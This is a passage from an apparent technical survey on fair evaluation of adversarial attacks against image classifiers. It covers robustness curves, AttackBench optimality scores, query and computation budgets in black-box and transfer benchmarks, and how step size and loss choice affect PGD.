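1. Until the first success, FMN estimates the distance to the decision boundary by treating the classifier as linear. In ℓ∞ it divides L by the sum of the absolute gradient values and adds the result to the size of the current change. With L = 3 and a gradient sum of 150, the estimate is 0.02 more, or about 5/255.
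2. If the current image is adversarial, FMN shrinks ε by a small fraction to look for a closer one.
3. If the image has stopped being adversarial after an earlier success, FMN enlarges ε by a small fraction.

The fraction decreases over the run, so the search moves back and forth across the boundary by smaller and smaller amounts. FMN returns the closest adversarial example it found.

A fixed-budget attack such as PGD does not adjust ε itself, so an evaluator has to run it at several values of ε. Dong and colleagues use a binary search to find the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds on each image. *AttackBench* uses ten runs per image. In ℓ∞, it starts at ε = 1/255 and doubles ε after each failure. If the attack fails at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 but succeeds at 8/255, the six remaining runs narrow the interval between 4/255 and 8/255. All ten runs share one query budget, so each can use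 only about a tenth of it.

Every distance an attack finds is an upper bound on the true minimum, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one.

### AttackBench

*AttackBench*, published at the AAAI conference in 2025, uses these curves to rank attacks. It covers 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and the original authors' code. Counting each version once per norm it supports gives 102 implementations: 6 for ℓ0, 21 for ℓ1, 42 for ℓ2 and 33 for ℓ∞. AttackBench tested all 102 on five CIFAR-10 classifiers with the full test set, then dropped some that did poorly and tested 35 on four ImageNet classifiers with 5,000 validation images. These counts add up to 650 experiments, although the paper and AttackBench's website both give 815.

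Each attack may use at most 2,000 queries per image, where a forward pass and a backward pass count as one query each. This allows 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. To enforce the limit without editing anyone's code, the developers wrapped each classifier in a program that counts the passes. Once an image's queries run out, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish without crashing but makes no further progress. The wrapper also saves the closest adversarial example found, because many implementations return their last image even when an earlier one was better.

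Nobody knows the true minimum distances, so the developers use the best results of the whole pool as a reference. For each image they take the smallest distance that any attack found, and these distances define the curve of an imaginary best attack. Let ε₀ be the budget at which this reference curve reaches zero. The optimality of attack a on one classifier is

optimality(a) = (ρ(0)·ε₀ − Areaₐ) / (ρ(0)·ε₀ − Area_best),

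where ρ(0) is the accuracy on unaltered images and both areas run from 0 to ε₀. A score of 1 means that the attack's curve has the same area as the reference curve, and a score of 0 means that the attack broke nothing below ε₀. The formula printed in *AttackBench* has ρ(ε₀) instead of ρ(0), but its text describes the accuracy on unaltered images, and Scionis and colleagues write ρ(0) in their version.

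For example, suppose a classifier gets four images right and the pool consists of two attacks:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Best of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Area up to ε₀ = 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.25 |

The area is the mean of the distances, with any distance above 4 counted as 4. Both attacks score (4 − 2.5) / (4 − 2.25) ≈ 0.86. But at ε = 4, A succeeds on every image and B fails on one, so robust accuracy is 0% under A and 25% under B. Because the area is only measured up to 4, B would have the same score if it had needed a change of 500 on image 4, or had never succeeded on it.

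The formula can also be written as a sum over images. For each image that the classifier got right, an attack scores ε₀ − dᵢ, or 0 if dᵢ exceeds ε₀. Its optimality is its total score divided by the total that the best distances would give. Here that is 6/7 for both attacks. Images that can be attacked with small perturbations therefore have the most weight, and the hardest image has no weight.

However, the hardest image sets ε₀. If both attacks break a fifth image at a distance of 10, ε₀ rises from 4 to 10, and the scores become 30/31 ≈ 0.97 for A and 29/31 ≈ 0.94 for B. The results on the first four images are unchanged, but both scores are much higher and A now leads. With thousands of test images, each image has little direct weight, but the hardest one still determines the range of perturbation sizes over which the score is averaged.

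### What the ranking found

The developers average an attack's optimality over the classifiers for each dataset and rank the attacks by this average. The leading attacks were:

| Norm | CIFAR-10, first and second | ImageNet, first and second |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 98.4%, FMN 85.3% | σ-zero 99.8%, FMN 87.5% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2%, APGD-ℓ1 90.9% | APGD-ℓ1 98.0%, PDPGD 97.3% |
| ℓ2 | DDN 92.9%, APGD 92.9% | DDN 98.6%, targeted APGD 98.1% |
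| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD 97.6%, APGD 97.5% | targeted APGD 99.2%, PDPGD 98.2% |

APGD is Croce and Hein's version of PGD and adjusts its own step size. The other attacks in the table are minimum-norm attacks. APGD came first or second in most of the rankings even though it had to divide its queries among ten runs. No attack scored 100%, so every attack missed at least one closer adversarial example that another attack in the pool found.

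Many of the gaps between first and second place are small, and the averages hide large differences between classifiers. Among ℓ0 attacks, VFGA scored 94.3% and FMN 84.5% on a classifier with a certified defence, but on an undefended network VFGA scored 66.9% and FMN 87.5%. An evaluator testing one particular classifier would learn more from the per-classifier scores.

Different implementations of the same attack often got very different results. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ1, the original APGD code scored 90.9% and the version in the ART library about 26%. ART's version makes five random starts by default instead of one, so it used up its queries before it could try smaller perturbation budgets. On ImageNet, the original code scored 36.2% in ℓ2 and 39.1% in ℓ∞, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 95.9% and 97%. These two versions use different loss functions by default. Cinà and colleagues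 conclude that evaluators should audit an implementation before relying on it. The benchmark ranks programs with their default settings under a particular query limit, so an attack's low score may be due to a default that its user could change in one line of code.

Some of the problems were programming errors. The original code for the BB attack crashes if any image in the batch is still correctly classified after the attack's first step. In the TorchAttacks library, DeepFool can fail because a label index is out of range, and Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN crashes during projection. The paper mentions five such errors but describes only these three.

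A curve can reveal faults that testing at a single budget would miss. With no limit on ε, an attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else, so a working attack should succeed every time. Foolbox's version of BB succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images in ℓ1 without a limit, which suggests that the attack is faulty rather than that the classifier is robust. But near-total success without a limit doesn't show that an attack is good. The fast gradient sign method reached 97.6% in ℓ∞, but its optimality was only 62.9% because it needed larger changes than necessary.

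### Building an ensemble from the pool

Taking the best result for each image from a pool of attacks gives a better estimate than any single attack, but the whole pool takes far more queries than most people can run. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis and colleagues looked for combinations of attacks that come close to the pool's best results under a fixed total number of queries.

Their pool has seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN and a new minimum-norm version of APGD. They ran these attacks without a target and then aimed them at each of the nine most likely wrong labels, counting any misclassification as a success. Where an attack allowed it, they also tried five random restarts. Each run could use up to 1,000 queries, and they recorded the best distance every 10 queries so they could later work out what any division of queries among the attacks would have achieved.

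Trying every division would take too long, so they used a greedy algorithm:

1. Start with no queries assigned to any attack.
2. For every attack, consider raising its share to each higher multiple of 100, up to 1,000.
3. Calculate how much each increase would raise the average optimality, and divide the gain by the number of added queries.
4. Make the increase with the largest gain per query.
5. Repeat until the total is used up or no increase helps.

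For example, the algorithm chooses an increase of 300 queries that raises the average by 0.6 points before an increase of 1,000 queries that raises it by 1 point. It never reverses a choice, so it may not find the best division of queries. The researchers saved the ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble contains the smaller ones, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and continue the same run later. In ℓ∞, the 4,000-query ensemble gives 800 queries to FMN and the rest to two versions of the new APGD with different loss functions.

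To test whether an ensemble chosen this way suits only the classifiers on which it was chosen, Scionis and colleagues randomly divided 30 defended networks into 17 for building the ensembles and 13 held out for testing, with both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks in each group. The average optimality of the two groups differed by less than 0.4 percentage points in every norm and at every query total.

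This is good evidence that the division of queries carries over to similar networks. It is weaker evidence that the division carries over to new kinds of defence, because at least seven of the 13 held-out networks come from the same papers as networks in the building group. The researchers also do not describe a corresponding split of the images.

### The comparison with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues compared their ensembles with AutoAttack. It tests one ε at a time, so they ran it at up to ten budgets per network and joined the results with straight lines to approximate a curve. For the 13 held-out networks and the 12,000-query ensembles, the results were:

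| Norm | Mean optimality, AutoAttack | Mean optimality, ensemble | Networks where the ensemble at least ties over the curve | Networks where it at least ties at the customary ε | Mean robust accuracy at the customary ε, compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

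Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. In ℓ2 the ensemble is clearly better by both measures, and even its 4,000-query version matches or beats AutoAttack on all 13 networks at the usual budget. In ℓ∞ the ensemble has the better curve on most networks, but AutoAttack is slightly stronger at the budgets that most papers report.

The optimality scores give the ensembles one advantage, because the reference curve comes from the same pool of attacks as the ensembles, and the greedy algorithm chose them to come close to such curves on the building group. AutoAttack is not in this pool, so its score depends on how closely it matches other attacks' results. Drawing straight lines between AutoAttack's test points adds an error whose direction depends on the curve's shape. Robust accuracy at a fixed ε has neither problem, which makes the ℓ2 result more convincing than the ℓ∞ one. However,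 a test at a single ε suits AutoAttack's design better, because the algorithm did not build the ensembles for any one ε.

AutoAttack used between 192 and 6,691 queries per image on the held-out networks in ℓ∞, since it needs few queries on networks that break easily. The ensemble was allowed 12,000, so it did slightly worse at the customary ℓ∞ perturbation size despite having more queries. However, its queries produce the whole curve, while AutoAttack's produce only one point.

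### Ranking defences by their curves

Scionis and colleagues also used AutoAttack to rank the defences at ten values of ε. Across these values, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and all ten moved by at least two in ℓ∞ on ImageNet. Yet in ℓ∞ they report only one pair of networks whose order reverses above the customary budget, which suggests that most of the ℓ∞ changes happen at smaller budgets. Dong and colleagues found that two well-known adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks changed places between 0.05 and 0.15, or roughly 13/255 and 38/255. Because this reversal happens above 8/255, it gives no reason to reconsider the ranking at that budget.

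To avoid choosing an ε, Scionis and colleagues score each defence by the area under its curve, divided by the area for a hypothetical best defence. For each image, this hypothetical defence has the largest distance of any network in the group. The resulting ranking can differ from the ranking at a single ε. Against the 12,000-query ensemble at 8/255 in ℓ∞, one CIFAR-10 network had a measured robust accuracy of 67.9% and another had 66.7%, but by area the second network scores 87.7% and the first 83.8%.

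The researchers suggest using these curves to save queries. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, they would reject the new defence, because more queries can only lower its curve further. The new defence would therefore do worse under the 12,000-query ensemble, but this does not prove that the established defence is more robust, since a stronger attack might lower its curve too.

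Their pool also contains only gradient-based white-box attacks. They acknowledge that it cannot fairly test defences with gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist. On such a defence, every attack in the pool might fail in the same way and still score well, because the reference they are scored against would be just as poor.

### Choosing between a curve and a single budget

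A robustness curve contains the result for every perturbation budget, so publishing it loses no information, though measuring it takes extra queries. It is harder to decide whether to summarize the curve by its value at one ε or by its average over all ε.

Averaging avoids an arbitrary choice of ε but still weights perturbation sizes arbitrarily. It gives equal weight to every ε up to ε₀, including changes too small to interest an attacker and changes so large that the picture may no longer show the same thing. Risse and colleagues, who favour curves, agree that evaluators still need a way to tell small changes from large ones. They found CIFAR-10 images of different classes only 0.27 apart in ℓ∞. With a budget of half that distance, about 34/255, both images can be changed into the same midpoint image, so no classifier can be robust on both. Differences between attacks at such budgets are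 weak evidence of how the attacks compare on the small changes that the threat model was meant to cover.

The optimality score also depends on the pool. In the example with five images, A led B by 0.97 to 0.94. Suppose a third attack does no better on the first four images but breaks the fifth at 4 instead of 10. Adding it to the pool lowers ε₀ back to 4, and A and B both score 0.86 again, although neither attack has changed. *AttackBench* recalculates all scores when a new attack improves the reference, so a score means little without the date and the list of attacks. Scores for different datasets are not comparable either. DDN's 98.6% on ImageNet and 92.9% on CIFAR-10 come from different images, classifiers and pools.

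Curve-based tests also give attacks a different task from tests at a single budget. A minimum-norm attack continues using queries to reduce a perturbation from 5/255 to 4/255, which makes no difference to a claim about 8/255. A fixed-budget attack has to divide its queries among many values of ε instead of using them all at 8/255. AttackBench's ranking therefore shows which attacks find small perturbations efficiently, and a different attack may be best for refuting a claim about a single budget.

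Robust accuracy at the stated ε is the right measure for a claim about that ε alone. A single budget is too narrow to support a general claim that one attack is better than another, and the two attacks' curves of robust accuracy against ε are better evidence than either summary score. If attack A's curve is lower at every ε, A is stronger on those images and that classifier, regardless of how the budgets are weighted or which other attacks are in the pool. If the curves cross, each attack is better over part of the range.

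Evaluators who cannot compute a full curve can test a few perturbation budgets. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports AutoAttack results at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. Another option is to report the severity of failures separately from their number. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) does this when auditing defences, and treats a failure at a smaller ε as more severe. The distinction is also useful for comparing attacks, because an average could give the same score to an attack that succeeds on a few images with tiny changes and one that succeeds on many images with larger changes.

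## Giving each attack the same computation and the same access

The robustness curves of two attacks are comparable only if both attacks had the same computation and the same access to the model. Running every attack for the same number of iterations, as researchers often do, may not equalise computation, because an iteration of one attack can require twenty times as much computation as an iteration of another. Differences in access can matter as much. In an experiment described below, an attack needed an average of 2,317 queries per image on its own, and 117 when the attacker also had four networks similar to the one under attack.

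### Why equal iterations are not equal computation

An iteration of PGD takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Some newer attacks compute many gradients before each step and average them. Variance tuning (VT), published in 2021, adds random noise to the image and runs backpropagation 20 times per iteration, as Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*. A hundred iterations of VT therefore require 2,000 gradient computations, compared with 100 for the same number of PGD iterations.

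Restarts and target labels multiply the cost again:

passes per image = restarts × target labels × iterations × passes per iteration.

On CIFAR-10, an untargeted PGD run with 100 iterations takes 200 passes per image. If the evaluator targets each of the nine wrong labels and restarts every run five times, the attack takes up to 9,000 passes per image. A results table might describe both as "PGD, 100 iterations".

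Early stopping reduces computation because an attack that stops at its first success uses its full allowance only on the images it fails to break. Suppose the cap is 1,000 passes and the attack breaks 60% of the images after 50 passes each. It then averages 430 passes per image, while an attack without early stopping uses all 1,000. Those extra passes bring no benefit if the score only records whether an image was broken. For a test at a fixed ε, the cap is therefore the quantity to equalise, and the average is useful extra information about the computation used.

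Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, found that which of two attacks does better can depend on whether they get equal iterations or equal time. They ran targeted transfer attacks on 100 ImageNet images at 16/255, using an ensemble of four networks to attack a fifth. At equal iterations, SMI-FGSM did slightly better than MIDI-FGSM, even when both ran for 100 iterations instead of the customary 40. But MIDI-FGSM is nearly twice as fast, and it did better when both had 30 minutes per batch of five images.

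The usual 40 iterations were also far too few for MIDI-FGSM. With more iterations, its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, and the longer run still took less time than 40 iterations of Admix-FGSM.

### Units of computation

AttackBench uses the simplest unit of computation for white-box attacks, a pass through the network, and counts forward and backward passes equally. A common alternative counts a backward pass as two forward passes, a ratio that comes from training. There, the backward pass computes two sets of derivatives for each layer, one for the layer's inputs and one for its weights, and each set takes about as much computation as the forward pass. An attacker needs only the input derivatives. If the software skips the weight derivatives, a backward pass takes closer to the computation of one forward pass than two.

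The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose attack A is ordinary PGD and attack B tries four step sizes after every gradient and keeps the best. Each iteration of B takes four forward passes and one backward pass, because the winning trial also serves as the forward pass for the next gradient. If A needs 100 iterations to break half the images and B needs 45, the costs are:

| Unit | Attack A | Attack B | Cheaper attack |
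|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations | 100 | 45 | B |
| Forward passes only | 100 | 180 | A |
| Forward and backward passes, counted equally | 200 | 225 | A |
| Backward pass counted as two | 300 | 270 | B |

If a backward pass takes as much computation as w forward passes, A uses the equivalent of 100 + 100w forward passes and B uses 180 + 45w. The two are equal at w = 80/55, or about 1.45. An evaluator can measure w on the actual network to find out which attack uses less computation.

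In black-box work, a query usually means one image submitted to the model under attack, and computation on the attacker's own machine isn't counted. This way of counting makes sense when the model's owner charges for queries, limits their rate or watches for suspicious ones. It makes less sense when the attacker has the model on their own hardware inside an encrypted enclave, where queries are unlimited and computing time is the main constraint.

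Run time includes every kind of computation, but it also depends on the hardware, the batch size and the quality of the code. Suya and colleagues ran only one experiment at a time so that other jobs would not distort the timings. They also tried the published code of an attack based on Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of the earlier answers to choose each new query. The code ran extremely slowly and the attack did not succeed, so they used a different Bayesian attack, BayesOpt. A comparison by run time would have penalised the first attack for its programming as well as its method.

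In one comparison where the attacks saw only the top label, BayesOpt had a higher success rate than RayS, a random-search attack, at low numbers of queries, but RayS had a much higher success rate for the same local run time. An attacker who pays for each query might therefore choose BayesOpt, and one with unlimited queries would choose RayS. When the attacks could see the probabilities of all labels, Square Attack did better than BayesOpt whether they were compared by queries or by local run time.

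### Query caps and the images an attack fails on

A query-based attack can continue almost indefinitely, so evaluators cap the number of queries and count an image as a failure if the attack reaches the cap without succeeding. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) allows 10,000 queries per image for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones. The targeted cap is higher because most targeted attacks could not produce a single adversarial example in 10,000 queries. The benchmark sets perturbation budgets of 0.03 in ℓ∞, slightly less than 8/255, and 3 in ℓ2.

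The benchmark covers 29 query-based attacks, of which 16 are score-based and 13 use only the model's top label. The test images are the full CIFAR-10 test set and 1,000 ImageNet validation images, one from each class. Zheng and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test on five random selections of this kind and found that the attacks' relative ranking stayed the same.

They report each attack's success rate together with its average and median number of queries, both taken over successful attacks only. This average can make a weak attack look efficient. Suppose two attacks run on 80 easy and 20 hard images with a cap of 10,000 queries:

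| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy images | breaks all, 100 queries each | breaks all, 200 queries each |
| Hard images | breaks all, 5,000 queries each | breaks none |
| Success rate | 100% | 80% |
| Average queries over successes | 1,080 | 200 |
| Average with each failure counted as 10,000 | 1,080 | 2,160 |
| Total queries divided by images broken | 1,080 | 2,700 |
| Median over all images | 100 | 200 |

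B is worse on every image, yet its average query count over successes is less than a fifth of A's. This is because A's average includes the hard images, which B fails to break. Counting each failure at the query cap corrects the order, but it still understates the number of queries B needs by an unknown amount. The median over all images avoids this problem as long as the attack breaks more than half of them.

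An attack's average query count over its successes depends heavily on how many hard images it breaks, and hard images are common enough for this to matter. On a ResNet-50, Zheng and colleagues found some images on which every attack failed or needed very many queries. When they plotted the network's decisions around these images, they found that the images lay far from the boundary with any other label. Other images are very easy. Suya and colleagues found that Square Attack succeeded on about 35% of images with its first query, which only adds random noise.

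The same average can hide the effect of a defence. BlackboxBench includes adversarially trained networks and a defence called RND, which adds random noise to every input. The attacks used about as many queries on the adversarially trained networks as on an ordinary ResNet-50, but succeeded much less often. With RND, they used more queries, but their success rate fell less than it did with adversarial training. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the two defences resist attacks in different ways. They may be right, but the similar query counts are weak evidence, because the average excludes the images that adversarial training protects.

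To compare how hard different networks are to attack, they divide the average number of queries by the success rate. This only partly corrects the problem. If the two columns of the table described one attack on two networks, the ratio would be 1,080 for the first network and 250 for the second. The second would look easier to attack, even though the attack succeeds on every hard image against the first network and on none against the second.

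A curve of success against queries avoids these difficulties. For each number of queries q, it shows the share of images the attack has broken within q queries. In the example, A reaches 80% after 100 queries and 100% after 5,000, while B reaches 80% after 200 and stays there. A's curve is never below B's, so A does at least as well as B at any cap. If two curves cross, which attack does better depends on the cap.

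Such curves work directly for score-based attacks with a fixed ε. In BlackboxBench, the curve for one of these attacks, AdvFlow, is nearly vertical because it reaches a high success rate but needs many queries for every image. Attacks that use only the top label usually start from an image that the model misclassifies and move it closer to the original. For these, Zheng and colleagues plot the size of the change against the number of queries. An evaluator could convert this into a success curve by recording how many queries each image takes to first come within ε of the original.

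### Comparing attackers who know the same things

Black-box attackers can differ greatly in what they know and what the model tells them. After surveying 164 black-box attacks published or posted up to 2023, Suya and colleagues classified them along four dimensions:

| Dimension | Settings, from least to most useful to the attacker |
|---|---|
| Interactive queries before the final attempt | none; allowed |
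| Feedback from each query | top label; scores for the top k labels; scores for all labels |
| Overlap of the attacker's data with the model's training distribution | none; partial; complete |
| Amount of data the attacker has at the start | too little to train a useful model; enough |

An attacker who downloads a network trained on data similar to the victim's benefits from that data without having it. Suya and colleagues therefore classify such an attack by the data used to train the downloaded network.

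The survey found several combinations that no attack had addressed, including some that real attackers are likely to face. Commercial services often return scores for only a few labels, but just one of the 164 attacks was designed for that setting. Attackers can easily collect large amounts of data that only partly resembles the victim's, yet no published attack assumed access to such data.

An attack that uses less information is a fair baseline for one that uses more, because an attacker can ignore information. An attack that uses the top label and its score should therefore beat one that uses only the label. In a targeted test with up to 100,000 queries, Suya and colleagues gave the top label's score to two attacks, the existing one for this setting and their own adaptation of Square Attack. The adaptation easily beat the existing attack, but SignFlip, which ignores the score, did better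 than the adaptation at most query counts. A paper that compared only the two attacks built for this setting would have missed the stronger baseline.

If the attack with more information wins, however, the reason may be the information rather than the method. This happened with ODS-RGF, an attack from 2020 that estimates the victim's gradient by testing directions taken from the gradients of other networks. Its inventors compared it with Square Attack, which uses no other networks, and ODS-RGF needed fewer queries. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four networks and used them in a simple way:

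1. Build an adversarial example for each image on the four networks.
2. Submit it to the victim.
3. If it fails, run Square Attack on that image.

In the setting of the original ODS-RGF experiment, the results were:

| Attack | Uses the four networks | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | no | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | yes | 100% | 117 |

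The hybrid succeeded on every image, so its low average of 117 queries cannot come from leaving out failures. The average would be about the same if the attack succeeded on the first query for 95% of the images and needed 2,317 queries for each of the rest. Suya and other researchers had published a similar hybrid before ODS-RGF appeared. The query counts leave out the computation on the four networks, which the attacker could do without contacting the victim.

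The same caution applies to BlackboxBench's overall rankings. MCG leads the score-based attacks, closely followed by PRGF, and CISA leads the attacks that see only the top label. All three use other networks to guide their queries. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues put MCG and PRGF in a separate category, and name Square Attack as the best random-search method and SignHunter as the best at estimating gradients from queries alone. They then rank all the score-based attacks together and call MCG the state of the art. MCG's lead shows that access to other networks is valuable, but an evaluator would have to compare MCG with an attack like Hybrid-Square to show that it uses this access well.

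### Transfer attacks and their baselines

In work on transfer attacks, the substitute model is usually called the surrogate, and the model under attack is called the victim. In the strictest setting, the attacker cannot query the victim before submitting the finished image. Success depends on how well the attack searches and how similar the surrogate and victim are, so two attacks are comparable only if they use the same surrogates and victims.

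The attacker also has no reliable way to tell when to stop. Suya and colleagues found that attacks fooled all the surrogates almost immediately, while success on the victim was still low and continued to rise for hundreds of seconds. An attacker who stopped as soon as the surrogates were fooled would lose much of the attack's strength. Running until the loss on the surrogates levels off does not always work either. Against an adversarially trained victim, one attack's success peaked after about ten iterations, although the loss on the surrogates kept rising until the end.

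In 2023, Li and colleagues built TA-Bench to test more than 30 transfer attack methods under common conditions. It uses ten networks both as surrogates and as victims, including older convolutional networks and newer vision transformers. They ran the attacks for 100 iterations with ε = 8/255 on 5,000 ImageNet images that every victim had classified correctly, then measured the victims' accuracy on the perturbed images.

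Li and colleagues paid particular attention to VT, IR and TAIG, which average gradients over several randomly altered copies of the image. Each method's inventors had credited its success to a more specific idea. For each method, Li and colleagues built a plain baseline that made the same kind of alterations and ran as many backward passes per iteration, but left out the specific idea. All three baselines outperformed the corresponding methods. The extra gradients and random changes therefore seem to account for most of the methods' advantage, and the specific ideas may have contributed nothing.

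TA-Bench also showed that how much a method helps depends on the basic attack it is added to. With I-FGSM, which is essentially PGD started from the original image, the victims' average accuracy was 91.58%. Adding NAA, which targets important features inside the surrogate, lowered it to 72.65%. Li and colleagues then searched for a better basic attack by combining random noise, resizing, shifting and other image changes with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next. The best combination reduced accuracy to 42.42% without NAA and 42.60% with it, so NAA's 19-point advantage disappeared. This combination makes only one altered copy of the image per iteration, so its strength does not come from computing additional gradients. Some other methods remained useful. For example, SE lowered accuracy from 36.58% to 18.61% with one transformer as the surrogate.

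### The 2026 review of transfer attacks

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, February 2026) reviewed more than one hundred transfer attacks. The evaluation used 1,000 images from a dataset made to match ImageNet, an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, and 10 iterations for untargeted attacks or 300 for targeted ones. Most attacks used a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The evaluation measured success on the ResNet-50, seven other ordinary networks and five defences.

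Many newer attacks did worse than older ones. Among attacks that change how the gradient is computed or used, VMI-FGSM, which is VT with momentum, had an average success rate of 52.7%. Ten of the 21 attacks listed after it scored lower, including AI-FGTM at 36.3% and AdaMSI-FGM at 39.9%. Among attacks that alter the image before computing the gradient, DEM, an early method, scored 68.1%, and seven of the 15 listed after it scored lower. Wang and colleagues attribute this to papers leaving out relevant baselines. The best recent attacks scored much higher than VMI-FGSM and DEM, with MEF reaching 77.5% in the first group and OPS 91.2% in the second.

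These comparisons give every attack the same number of iterations but not the same computation. VMI-FGSM computes 20 gradients per iteration, or about 200 in ten iterations, whereas AI-FGTM computes ten. AI-FGTM also scored lower than MI-FGSM, a plain momentum attack that computes one gradient per iteration and scored 38.3%, so its poor result does not depend on VMI-FGSM's extra gradients. AdaMSI-FGM scored slightly higher than MI-FGSM, so the difference in computation might partly explain why it scored lower than VMI-FGSM.

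Giving more iterations to attacks that need less computation per iteration may not make the comparison fair. In BlackboxBench, most transfer attacks reached roughly their best results after 50 iterations, but MI-FGSM and several other momentum attacks did best at exactly ten and then got worse. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to momentum building up too far, and smaller steps largely corrected it. A limit of ten iterations therefore suits some momentum attacks unusually well and may stop other attacks too early. For an attack with one gradient per iteration, a better control would use the additional passes to average gradients, as the TA-Bench baselines did.

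The review's averages also mix two kinds of access, because they include the success rate on the ResNet-50 surrogate, where the attacker has the weights. This can change how targeted attacks rank. An attack called SU averaged 10.8% and one called IDAA averaged 8.7%, but SU succeeded on every image against the surrogate and IDAA on only 34.3%. Without the surrogate, SU's average falls to 3.4% and IDAA's to 6.6%, which makes IDAA the better transfer attack.

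Success rates against the defences can also be misleading, because the review counts every wrong label as a success, even if the victim misclassified the image before the attack. Many untargeted attacks with very different strengths scored between 39% and 42% on the adversarially trained network. The network would probably have made most of those errors on the unaltered images. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by using only images that every victim classified correctly.

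Wang and colleagues name several other causes of unfair comparison:

- Some papers compare attacks from different categories, for example by testing a new way of altering images only against attacks that modify the gradient. Since an attacker can often combine the two, the review recommends comparing attacks within a category and testing separately how well they combine.
- Networks with the same name can have different weights. Newer versions of the ResNets in the torchvision library had stronger data augmentation in training and are more robust, so an attack tested on old weights may look better than one tested on new ones.
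- Some evaluators submit unrounded numbers to the victim, although a real attacker usually has to save the result as an image file.
- Many recent attacks gain their advantage by computing gradients on several copies of the image, and their inventors do not always report the cost.

Li and colleagues found a similar problem with image preparation. Deployed classifiers usually resize and crop an image before classifying it, but many papers had left out some or all of these steps. Restoring them raised the victims' average accuracy against the same I-FGSM images from 86.16% to 87.79%. The difference is small, but larger than some of the gaps between competing attacks.

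## How step size, loss function and other settings change an attack's result

Two runs of an attack with the same perturbation budget, computation and access can give very different results if their settings differ. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, ran 100 iterations of PGD against a CIFAR-10 network and measured a robust accuracy of 79.12%, above the 73.71% at the top of RobustBench's leaderboard. When they changed only the loss function, the network's measured robust accuracy fell to 40.07%.

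### Step size, iterations, restarts and targets

If PGD's step size α is too small, the attack runs out of iterations before it can use the whole budget. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8 levels and α = 0.1, 40 iterations can move a value by at most 4 levels. If α is too large, the attack can't converge. At α = 2ε, one step moves a value from one end of its allowed range to the other, so the attack only tries images in which nearly every value has changed by the full 8 levels.

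Croce and Hein ran 1,000 iterations of PGD with momentum on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using seven step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. For all but the smallest step sizes, the loss soon stopped rising, and the smallest ones did not give better final results. More iterations therefore don't make up for a badly chosen step size.

Random restarts help when the loss has several peaks within the budget and a single run climbs the wrong one. They can't help if the gradient is zero or misleading wherever the attack starts. The starting point can also decide a close comparison. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris et al., 2024) started every attack in its comparison from the same point, so that none could benefit from a luckier start.

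The choice of target labels can matter more than any of these. Croce and Hein compared an untargeted attack with five random restarts to a version that targeted, in turn, the nine wrong labels with the highest scores on the unaltered image. Nine targets cover every wrong label on CIFAR-10 but less than 1% of them on ImageNet. The targeted version gave a lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the largest drop cited here was from 48.41% to 35.93% on one network. Nine targets take almost twice as many iterations as five restarts, which may account for some of the smaller gaps. On MNIST, the untargeted version did better on six of nine networks.

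### How cross-entropy loses its gradient

PGD usually maximises the cross-entropy loss. Let zᵢ be the network's score for label i (its logit), and let pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) be the probability it assigns to that label. For an image with the correct label y, the loss is

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Its gradient with respect to the image is

∇L = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ = Σ pᵢ∇(zᵢ − z_y),

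where the sums after the first equals sign run over the wrong labels. The second form follows because the probabilities of the wrong labels add up to 1 − p_y. Each term raises one wrong score relative to the correct one, weighted by the probability of that wrong label. If the network is almost certain of the correct label, all the weights are close to zero.

Multiplying every score by a constant a > 0 doesn't change which score is highest, so the network returns the same label for every image. But it changes the limit on the probability of a wrong label i to exp(−a(z_y − zᵢ)), where z_y and zᵢ are the original scores of the correct and wrong labels. If the correct score leads by 2, this limit is 0.14 for a = 1, about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for a = 10 and about 10⁻⁸⁷ for a = 100. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero, and when the probabilities of all wrong labels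 are zero, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is zero too. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can still use a tiny gradient, but a zero gradient leaves the pixel unchanged.

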